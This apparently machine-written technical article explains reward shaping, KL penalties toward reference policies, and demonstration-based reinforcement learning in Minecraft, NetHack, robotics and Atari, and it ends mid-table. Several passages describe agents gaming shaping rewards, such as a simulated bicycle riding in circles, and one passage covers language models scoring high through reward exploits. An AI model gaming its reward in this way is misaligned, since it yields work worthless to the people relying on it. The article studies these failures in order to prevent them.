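# Anchoring reinforcement learning to a reference policy with demonstrations or KL penalties

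## Reward shaping, reference policies and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer specifies the reward and leaves the agent to find the behaviour that earns it. This works well only when rewards come often. When they are rare, designers can help in two broad ways. In reward shaping, they add rewards for steps that look like progress. In anchoring, they give the agent an existing policy, a rule for acting learned from people or from an earlier agent, and have the agent start from it, learn alongside it or stay close to it. Designers have anchored agents for Atari games, StarCraft II and the board game Diplomacy. They have also anchored language models, most famously with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from the original.

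### States, actions and returns

Jette Randløv's work on training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle illustrates the basic parts of reinforcement learning. Randløv (1998) described it in a Danish physics magazine, in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation. For the bicycle, this was the angle, speed and acceleration of its lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. The agent then picks an action, which for the bicycle was a twist of the handlebars and a shift of the rider's weight. The simulator computes the next state and a reward, which is a single number. Randløv's agent received a negative reward when the bicycle fell over.

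A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. The aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 37 to the return. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from following that policy from that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount together make up a Markov decision process.

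Randløv pointed to two difficulties with learning from so little information. First, the agent can learn from a punishment that something went wrong, but not what it should have done instead, which might have been to turn the handlebars harder or not to turn them at all. Second, the punishment comes only after the bicycle has fallen, so the agent can't tell which of the preceding turns left and right caused the fall. The agent fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

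Many tasks have sparse rewards, which arrive only after a long run of correct actions. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must reach for, grasp and place an object, and registers success only when the whole sequence is complete. An agent that starts by acting at random may never see such a reward. If a task needs twenty correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random play succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Until the first success, the agent has no reward signal to tell better policies from worse ones.

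### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reward shaping borrows a method from animal training, in which trainers reward steps toward a behavior instead of waiting for the animal to perform it by chance. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. In reinforcement learning, the designer keeps the task reward R, which defines what the agent should achieve, and adds a shaping reward F for intermediate steps. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it by R.

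The best-known failure involved the same bicycle. Once the agent could balance, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained it to balance and ride to a goal together. At first, progress towards the goal earned the agent a bonus, but moving further from it carried no penalty. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their remark that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". Parr's lecture says the bonus was for balancing, which does not match the two researchers' account. The lecture also describes a similar case from robot soccer, where a bonus for getting the ball can produce a robot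 that vibrates against the ball and never shoots.

The agent had learned a policy that was good under R + F but useless under R. An added term causes a distortion when it changes which policy is optimal, as F did here.

Klassen's slides reduce the bicycle example to a chain of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step along the chain gives a reward of −1, the last step into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. With an added bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going back and forth once gives a total of 1. The agent can repeat this forever, so it can always increase its total reward by delaying its arrival at the goal.

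### Potential-based shaping

In this small example the repair is easy to see: if a step forward earns 3, a step back should cost 3. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned that repair into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a score, for instance for closeness to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is then the discounted change in the score:

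F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This shaping reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In the chain, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a step forward a reward of 2 and a step back a reward of −4. The round trip therefore has a total reward of −2, the same as before shaping.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path of T steps, and each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

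γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the path never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero. Shaping then changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not just the best one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Single steps around a loop may still earn positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma points out, but no policy can raise the discounted total of that reward by looping.

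The conditions matter, because practical systems often break them.

- The potential must depend on the state alone and stay fixed during training. Later work by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) allows it to change over time, provided that each step uses the potential in force on departure for s and the one in force on arrival for s′.
- Without a discount, every policy must eventually reach an absorbing state, one that the agent cannot leave and that pays nothing further.
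- When episodes have an end, the potential must be zero at every terminal state, a requirement that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ (2017). Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the episode stopped, and a bicycle that fell over near the goal would keep its pay for getting there.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have the potential form, there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy. It may still do no harm in the designer's environment, but the designer has no guarantee of this without knowing more about how that environment works.

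The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. A poor potential can send exploration to the wrong part of the state space and slow learning arbitrarily, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) acknowledges about its own method. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, since the shaped rewards then show the best action one step ahead, but a designer who had that function would already have solved the task.

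Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for learners that keep a table of action values, adding a potential-based shaping reward has the same effect as leaving the reward alone and starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. Bahrpeyma adds that the learner must choose actions by comparing values within a state, and that the equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks.

Much of the shaping used in practice lacks the potential form, which guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes shaping rewards as code, some of which include penalties for standing still. These rewards do not have the potential form, and the paper claims no guarantee for them. It separates two hazards. A bonus that the agent can earn at every step may make prolonging an episode more attractive than finishing it. A one-time bonus for reaching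 a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which route the agent prefers. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to restore the guarantee by converting any shaping reward into potential form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can alter the optimal policy. Behboudian's group instead shrank the shaping reward to zero by the end of training.

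### KL divergence and its two directions

Shaping rewards with a potential requires someone to score states. Scoring a StarCraft position or a half-written answer is hard, and it is often much easier to find examples of people acting well. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions that a person or other expert took in them. A network trained to predict those actions becomes a policy, and it can serve as a reference policy, which is an existing policy that guides or restrains a new one. Keeping the new policy close to the reference requires a measure of how far apart two policies are.

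The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes y,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

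The KL divergence between two policies depends on their order, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose the reference picks between two moves with equal probability and the trained policy always plays the first. Then KL(policy ‖ reference) is log 2, about 0.69 nats, but KL(reference ‖ policy) is infinite because the reference sometimes plays the second move, which the policy never plays.

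In this setting people call KL(policy ‖ reference) the reverse KL and KL(reference ‖ policy) the forward KL. The reverse KL is large when the policy does things the reference would hardly ever do, but it penalises the policy only slightly for dropping some of the reference's behaviours. The forward KL is large when the policy has stopped doing things the reference does. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, connects the two directions to where the samples come from. Ordinary supervised training on recorded data minimises a forward KL from the data to the policy, so imitating demonstrations pushes a policy to cover everything the demonstrators did. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy being trained, and the penalty practitioners add is a reverse KL.

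The reverse KL is also easy to estimate. The model being trained writes an answer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the trainer subtracts the log-probability under the reference from the log-probability under the trained model, then adds up the differences. The estimate from one answer is noisy, but the average over many answers approaches the true value.

### The reward-tilted reference

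Take the simplest case, in which the agent gives one answer y and receives a reward r(y). Write π for the trained policy and π_ref for the reference. The KL-penalized objective is

J(π) = average of r(y) under π − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number beta, greater than zero, sets the price of each nat of divergence. A larger value holds the policy closer to the reference.

This objective has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and gathering everything under one sum gives

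J(π) = −beta × Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/beta)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

Substituting this into the line above leaves

J(π) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique optimal policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof; using a Lagrange multiplier gives the same result.

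Lambert calls π_opt the reward-tilted reference, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/beta) and the results rescaled to sum to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this exponential form to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Ziegler and colleagues applied the KL penalty to language models trained on human preferences in 2019.

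In a small example, a model can give three answers to a question. The reference policy almost always gives one of the first two, but the third earns by far the highest reward. Which answer the model favors after training depends heavily on beta.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at beta = 4 | Optimum at beta = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
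| Second | 0.29 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Third | 0.01 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

At beta = 4 the multipliers exp(r/beta) are 1, 1.28 and 2.72. The third answer's probability grows by the largest factor, but it starts so low that it only rises from 1% under the reference policy to about 2%. At beta = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.4 and 2,981, and the third answer's probability rises from 1% to about 90%.

At beta = 0.5 the optimum lies 3.95 nats from the reference, so the penalty subtracts 1.97 from an average reward of 3.72 and leaves about 1.74. A policy that always gave the third answer would get the full reward of 4 and a penalty of 2.30, which leaves 1.70. That is slightly worse, which is why the optimum keeps a little probability on the other two answers. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero would stay at zero for any beta, since no multiplier can raise it. This is rare in language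 models, which give nearly every string of words at least a tiny probability.

The table doesn't show whether the third answer is a brilliant solution that the reference seldom finds or an exploit, which scores 4 because of a flaw in the reward and is worthless to the person who asked. The formula uses only each answer's reference probability and reward, which are the same in both cases, so the optimum is the same too. Raising beta therefore suppresses the brilliant solution along with the exploit, and lowering it lets both through. The penalty can favor good answers over exploits of equal reward only to the extent that the reference already gives the exploits a lower probability.

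The optimum also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that replacing the reverse KL with a forward KL changes the solution to beta × π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three answers at beta = 0.5, this gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.05 and 0.86. The first answer has no reward but is more probable than the second, because a forward KL heavily penalizes giving low probability to answers the reference policy favors.

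### Four places where a reference can enter

The KL penalty is only one way to use a reference. In the 1990s, Stefan Schaal studied how to prime a reinforcement learner with demonstrations, reasoning that people seldom learn a task from scratch. His *Learning From Demonstration* discusses priming parts of the learner that include its estimates of how good each action is. Later systems bring in the reference at any of four points, often at more than one.

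A designer can train a network to imitate demonstrations, then continue training from the resulting weights with reinforcement learning. This changes neither the reward nor the optimal policy. But nothing keeps the agent near its starting point, so later training can erase what it learned from the demonstrations.

The designer mixes demonstrations into the stored experience the agent learns from. The agent can then learn from successful sequences, including their rewards, long before it could produce one itself.

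The designer can add an **auxiliary loss** to the training loss, which penalizes the agent for disagreeing with the reference policy at each state it visits. This penalty is not part of the reward, so when the agent chooses an action, it does not account for the disagreements that action will lead to later.

The designer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. Future divergence from the reference policy then lowers the agent's return, so the agent can plan to avoid it.

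An auxiliary loss and a penalty in the reward can look nearly identical in code, yet they can produce opposite behaviour. Suppose an agent is at a fork where the reference policy goes left or right with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where the reference takes an action with reward 4 with probability 0.01 and otherwise takes an action with reward 0. With beta equal to 1 and no discounting, the tilted policy takes the rewarding action at the second choice about 36% of the time, which gives an average reward of 1.42 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.99. With an auxiliary loss, the agent at the fork compares 1.42 on the right with 1 on the left, and goes right 60% of the time. With the penalty in the reward, the value of going right falls to 1.42 − 0.99 = 0.43, and the agent goes left 64% of the time.

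The general formula for tasks with many steps has the same shape as the one for a single answer. As *Advantage Matching* (2026) sets it out, the optimal policy is

π_opt(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / beta )

Here Q(s,a) is the return after taking action a in state s, minus all future KL penalties, and V(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The tilt therefore depends on all future rewards and KL penalties, not just the next reward.

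Written this way, the penalty is an extra term in the reward, like the bicycle's bonus for progress. It does not have the potential form either, since its size depends on the probability of the action as well as the states before and after. It can therefore change which policy is optimal. In the table above, the task reward alone would make the third answer certain, and neither value of beta does. But the penalty gives the designer a way to guide the policy with behaviour that worked at least once, without writing a list of bonuses. The question is whether a reference policy can convey how to act without introducing distortions, as shaping rewards do.

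## Pretraining on demonstrations in Minecraft and NetHack

The simplest way to anchor reinforcement learning is to start it from the weights of a policy trained by imitation. The best-known early example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a network to predict expert players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move 57% of the time in held-out positions. They then copied its weights into a second network and trained that by reinforcement learning against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second network beat the first in more than 80% of games.

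After the second network was copied from the imitation network, nothing tied it to human play. AlphaGo picks its moves by looking ahead, and it uses a policy network to suggest which moves to explore. The imitation network worked better for this than the second network, even though the second was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on the single best one. Losing that variety did little harm in Go, because the program could keep both networks and every game ended in a win or a loss that the agent could learn from. The loss matters much more when most of the reward is thousands of actions away.

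### Turning videos into demonstrations

In the video game Minecraft, players start with nothing in a randomly generated world and work their way up from wood to stone, iron and diamond tools. An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second must hold the attack button for 60 actions in a row to get one log from a tree. If it pressed the button with probability 1/2 at each action, it would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

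The web has a huge number of videos of people playing Minecraft, but they show only the screen, and a demonstration must also include the player's actions. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) recovers the actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from video which action the player took at each moment. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained this model on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors, recorded with their keypresses and mouse movements. The model uses frames from both before and after each moment, so it can often identify an action by its effect. This is easier than the task of a policy, which must predict the player's next action from past frames alone.

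The inverse dynamics model correctly predicted 90.6% of keypresses in recordings it had not trained on. Baker and colleagues used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labelled play. They later found that 100 hours of contractor recordings would have been nearly enough to train the inverse dynamics model.

The policy could chop down trees and occasionally build a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It made 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. The team then continued the imitation training on one of two narrower datasets. Training on videos of people starting a new game raised the rate of table-making 2.5-fold, and training on recordings of contractors building a simple house raised it 213-fold. Yet in preliminary experiments with reinforcement learning, the agent that started from the new-game policy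 overtook the one that started from the house-building policy after 800,000 episodes.

### The diamond pickaxe

The goal for reinforcement learning was to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes. This usually takes a proficient player more than 20. Even with a pretrained policy, Baker and colleagues did not leave the agent to find such a distant reward. They also rewarded it for the items it needed along the way:

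| Items | Total reward for the expected quantity of each item |
| --- | --- |
| Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 |
| Coal, torches | 2 |
| Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Diamonds, diamond pickaxe | 8 |

The agent received 1/20 for each plank, for instance, up to 20 planks. Only diamonds and diamond pickaxes had no limit.

If the task is to make a diamond pickaxe, the rewards for the other items are shaping rewards, and they are not potential-based. Baker and colleagues note that the fastest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, leaving the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a crafting table to make the next item, a stone pickaxe, so the reward for cobblestone can teach it a behavior that makes the next step harder to learn.

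The reference policy entered twice, first as the starting weights and then through an auxiliary loss:

loss = ρ × KL(π_pretrained ‖ π)

DeepMind's StarCraft II agent AlphaStar had used a similar term. The KL loss is a forward KL, so it is large when the agent stops doing things that the pretrained policy does. It replaced the usual entropy bonus, which encourages an agent to vary its actions at random. When the agent has not yet learned which action is better, the KL loss pulls it toward what people tend to do in that situation.

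The weight ρ started at 0.2 and fell by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, which left it at about 0.027. In earlier trials, a high weight kept the agent from pursuing the reward, and a low one failed to protect its skills. Lowering the weight gradually protects skills early on and gives the reward more influence later.

The results depended on both the pretraining and the KL loss:

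| Starting policy | KL loss | Reward per episode | What the agent learned to obtain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | No | Almost none | Occasional sticks, from breaking leaves |
| Imitation of all videos | Yes | About 13 | Items up to iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Further imitation of new-game videos | Yes | About 25 | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
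| Further imitation of new-game videos | No | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent found diamonds slightly more often than people but turned them into a pickaxe far less often.

Without the KL loss, the agent learned to obtain only the four items that its starting policy could already make. Baker and colleagues think it lost its other skills before it had a chance to use them. For example, the imitation policy had trained on videos of people smelting iron, but it never got far enough in its own games to try. While an agent is still learning to collect wood, it gets no reward for keeping what it learned about furnaces.

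Some of the KL loss's benefit may also have come from steadier training. Without it, the agent did not even learn to collect logs at the standard learning rate, so the run without the KL loss used a rate about a seventh as large, the best of five settings. Baker and colleagues suspect that the KL loss also prevents large, damaging changes early in training. All these runs used the item rewards, so they do not show how far the pretrained policy would have got with a reward for the pickaxe alone.

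### How fine-tuning erases skills

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) measured this loss of skills directly in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divide a task's states into close states, which the agent meets from the start, and far states, which it can reach only through the close ones. A pretrained policy may act well in the far states but make mistakes in the close ones.

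At first the agent rarely gets past the close states, so nearly all its training data comes from them. Each update changes weights that the network also uses in the far states. If an update damages the policy there, the agent's reward doesn't fall, because it isn't visiting those states. The damage builds up until the agent learns to get through the close states, and when it reaches the far states, it no longer has the skill it learned in pretraining.

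One of their toy examples has only two weights. An agent must walk right along a line to fetch an apple, then walk left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, where c is a fixed number, and it steps right with probability

σ(w × observation + b)

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The agent starts with weights that it learned on the return trip alone.

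Suppose that c = 0.1, and that pretraining starts with both weights at zero and stops when the agent steps left 95% of the time on the way back. This behavior comes almost entirely from b, which is about −2.92, because the observation is too small for w to have much effect. The agent therefore also walks left on the way out, and reinforcement learning must raise b until it walks right. Once the agent steps right 95% of the time on the way out, it also steps right 94% of the time on the way back, and so carries the apple away from home. With c = 3, the same pretraining changes mainly w, and the agent already steps right 91% of the time on the way out. Forgetting also got worse when the apple was further away, because the agent took longer to reach the return trip.

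A network with millions of weights is harder to analyze, but Wołczyk and colleagues saw the same pattern in NetHack, a game of exploring randomly generated dungeons. Their starting policy was a network that another group had trained to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written program and the strongest NetHack bot, on 115 billion steps of play. The network was an imperfect copy and rarely left the first dungeon level. The team then trained it on the in-game score, with and without methods for preserving its skills. They evaluated each final agent on 1,000 games:

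| Training | What preserved the original skills | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | No further training | 5,218 |
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | No original skills | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Starting weights only | 647 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalty for changing weights that mattered most to the pretrained policy | 3,976 |
| Behavioural cloning loss | KL loss on states from AutoAscend's recorded games | 7,610 |
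| Kickstarting | Fading KL loss toward the pretrained policy on states the agent visits | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning lost almost all of the pretrained policy's score and ended slightly below training from random weights. With kickstarting, the same starting policy doubled its score. The comparison is flawed because the runs with a preservation method dropped the entropy bonus, which rewards random variation, while plain fine-tuning kept it. The bonus may have sped up the forgetting.

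Kickstarting did best in NetHack because the pretrained policy acted reasonably in most states the agent visited. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards, the team pretrained an agent only on the seventh room onward, then had it play from the first room. Plain fine-tuning sharply reduced the agent's success rate in the seventh room before the agent got there, and later practice did not fully restore it. Adding a cloning loss on states from the later rooms kept the success rate stable. Kickstarting failed completely because it made the agent copy the pretrained policy in the early rooms, where that policy had not been trained.

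The result was similar for a simulated robot arm that had to hammer a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall. Pretraining had covered only the last two steps. With the cloning loss, the arm completed all four in 80% of attempts, while plain fine-tuning did no better than training from random weights.

Even in NetHack, kickstarting had trouble preserving skills for states that the agent had not yet reached. Some branches of the dungeon contain Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Solving them gives no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. The agent met none of them early in training, so kickstarting gave it no practice at them. The cloning loss used AutoAscend's games, which included the puzzles, and preserved the skill better.

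Initializing a policy with pretrained weights does not distort the reinforcement learning objective, but the policy can still forget its pretrained behavior during training. A KL loss helps preserve that behavior only on the states where the designer applies it, and this is useful only if the reference policy acts well in those states.

### A reference that is too certain

A KL penalty can also keep an agent too close to its reference policy. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. In robot control, an action is usually a list of continuous numbers, such as forces at the joints. A common policy for such tasks outputs a Gaussian, or bell curve, for each number, with a mean μ for the preferred value and a variance σ² for how much the value may vary. Designers fit such a reference policy to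 demonstrations by maximizing the probability of the experts' recorded actions.

This fitting does little to constrain the variance in states that the demonstrations do not cover. The variance should be large there, because no demonstration shows what to do. Rudner and colleagues found that it instead shrank toward zero, which made the reference policy most certain in the states where it had the least information.

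The KL divergence then becomes enormous. For a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a reference with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, it is

KL(policy ‖ reference) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean differs from the reference mean by 0.5. The KL divergence is 1.6 nats at a reference variance of 0.25, 12.5 nats at 0.01 and 128 nats at 0.001. The gradient that pulls the action back toward the reference also grows, in inverse proportion to the reference variance. The agent then copies the network's unreliable prediction for a state missing from the expert demonstrations, even when another action would bring more reward.

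To isolate the effect of the variance, Rudner and colleagues gave agents references with identical means and different variances. The agents had to open a door with a simulated five-fingered hand, using 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success. Acting on the reference's mean succeeded about 80% of the time. When the variance came from ordinary neural-network methods, the trained agent succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse, so the penalty had made it much worse than its own reference. The agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the variance came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by comparing a new state with the recorded ones, and whose variance grows as the new state looks less like them.

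The neural-network references already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, which keeps the penalty from becoming infinite but did not solve the problem. The reference's variance must also increase away from the demonstrations, or the penalty will keep pulling the agent toward poor predictions. The Gaussian process met this requirement but took more computing time. On a simulated running task with 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

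### Robots that improve on their demonstrations

Robot developers now routinely combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Many start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model has learned mostly from people operating robots by remote control. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (September 2026) reports raising average success from 42% to 97% on four fast-moving tasks, including ball balancing and table soccer, with at most 10 minutes of robot practice.

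In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used the training data to keep a robot's behaviour close to its demonstrations. They had robots practise folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained before success. The training software used these predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than a set threshold, and the model learned to produce the kind of action that matched the label. During use, the robot's software gives the model only the "better" label.

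The reward had no KL penalty. But the demonstrations stayed in the training data, and after each round of practice Amin and colleagues retrained from the original pretrained weights instead of the latest ones. They found that this helped prevent drift over several rounds. On the laundry and espresso tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

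Another Physical Intelligence team used an explicit penalty. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, froze the large model and trained a small network to adjust the movements it proposed. At each decision, the small network minimizes

−Q(s, a) + beta × ‖a − a_ref‖²

where Q is the estimated return, a is the chosen movement and a_ref is the large model's proposal. For two Gaussians with the same fixed variance, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so this is close to a KL penalty. It is an auxiliary loss, since Q counts only the task reward, which is 1 when a human supervisor marks an attempt as a success.

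This penalty is equally strict in every state, an approach that had failed in the door-opening experiment. It probably did less harm here because the robots practised only the hardest few seconds of each task, after the large model had trained on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of that task. Success at driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. Xu and colleagues also tested the method on plugging in an Ethernet cable, removing one part at a time, and found that removing the penalty reduced performance the most.

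The penalty still allowed the robot to outperform the human demonstrators. Half of its attempts at the Ethernet task were faster than every human demonstration. The original model often approached the socket, backed away and tried again. After practice, the robot usually pushed the plug in with one smooth movement. If the plug caught, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it, which no demonstrator had done.

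## Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations on Atari games

Reinforcement learning can erase what an agent learned from demonstrations, so a designer may keep the demonstrations in the training data permanently. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) tried this at DeepMind in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, using a few episodes of human play per Atari game. Their algorithm, DQfD, adds a loss that pushes the estimated value of the demonstrated action above that of every other action in the same state. It does not add a shaping reward or turn the demonstrations into a potential function.

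### Q-learning and the replay buffer

DQfD is a form of Q-learning. One network estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent has no separate policy network and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one.

Each step of play produces a transition, which consists of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

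target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over all the actions a′ the agent could take next. Part of the target is an estimate, so each update carries information about a reward back by one step of the game. To keep the targets steady, the software computes them with an older copy of the network, which it updates periodically.

The agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The target does not depend on who chose the action, so the agent can train on transitions from human games just as it does on its own. DQfD uses prioritized replay, which samples a transition more often when the network's estimate for it was further from the target.

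### Four losses

Before the agent plays at all, DQfD trains the network on the demonstrations for 750,000 updates. It minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

| Loss | Formula | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step Q-learning | (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))² | 1 |
| Ten-step Q-learning | (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹r₉ + γ¹⁰ max Q(s₁₀, a′) − Q(s₀, a₀))² | 1 |
| Margin | max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E) | 1 |
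| Weight size | Sum of the squared network weights | 0.00001 |

The ten-step loss carries rewards back ten steps in a single update. The penalty on weight size helps keep the network from memorizing a small set of games. In the margin loss, a_E is the demonstrator's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for all others.

The margin loss deals with actions that the demonstrator never tried. Q-learning corrects only the value estimate for the action in the recorded transition. The network also estimates values for every other action, but the data provides no way to check them.

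Suppose that in some state the demonstrator jumps, which is worth 1.0, and the network happens to output 0.4 for moving left and 3.0 for moving right. The target for the previous step uses the maximum, so with no reward on that step it is 0.99 × 3.0 = 2.97, when it should be 0.99. The error then spreads to earlier states, and ten steps back the estimate is 2.71 instead of 0.90. An agent that acted on these estimates would also move right, even though no experience supports the value of that action.

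The margin loss in this state is the largest of 1.0, 0.4 + 0.8 and 3.0 + 0.8, minus 1.0, or 2.8. It falls to zero only when the value of every other action is at least 0.8 below that of the demonstrated one. If the Q-learning losses keep the value of jumping at 1.0, the other two values must drop to 0.2 or less. The target for the previous step is then the correct 0.99, and the agent jumps. The lower values are no better supported by data than 3.0 was, but they do harm only if one of the other actions really is better.

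The margin loss alone would not be enough. It ranks the actions within a state but does not make values consistent from one state to the next, which the agent needs to keep learning from rewards.

After pretraining, the agent plays and adds its own transitions to the buffer. New transitions eventually overwrite its older ones but never the demonstrations. The margin loss still applies to the demonstrations, while the agent's own transitions get only the other three losses.

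Demonstrations also receive a priority bonus. The chance of drawing a transition is proportional to (prediction error + ε)^0.4, where ε is 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's play. When the error is zero for both, a human transition is therefore about 16 times as likely to be drawn as one of the agent's.

### Results on 42 games

Hester and colleagues picked 42 Atari games at random. A human played each one between three and twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. They compared DQfD with pure imitation and with a strong Q-learning baseline that had no demonstrations.

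All the agents, including DQfD and the baseline, trained on a compressed version of the game's reward, sign(r) × log(1 + |r|). Earlier Atari agents had cut every reward down to 1, so 25,000 points counted the same as 10. The logarithm keeps larger rewards larger but shrinks the differences between them. A reward of 25,000 becomes 10.1 and a reward of 10 becomes 2.4, so five rewards of 10 outweigh one of 25,000.

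DQfD scored higher than the baseline over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the baseline needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD started with higher scores than pure imitation in 31 games. It eventually beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, whereas pure imitation scored below the demonstrator in every game.

The lead at the end of training was much less general. Comparing each agent's best stretch of 3 million steps, the baseline scored higher in 22 games and DQfD in 20. DQfD's largest gains came where rewards are hard to find:

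| Game | Best demonstration | Pure imitation | Baseline | DQfD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
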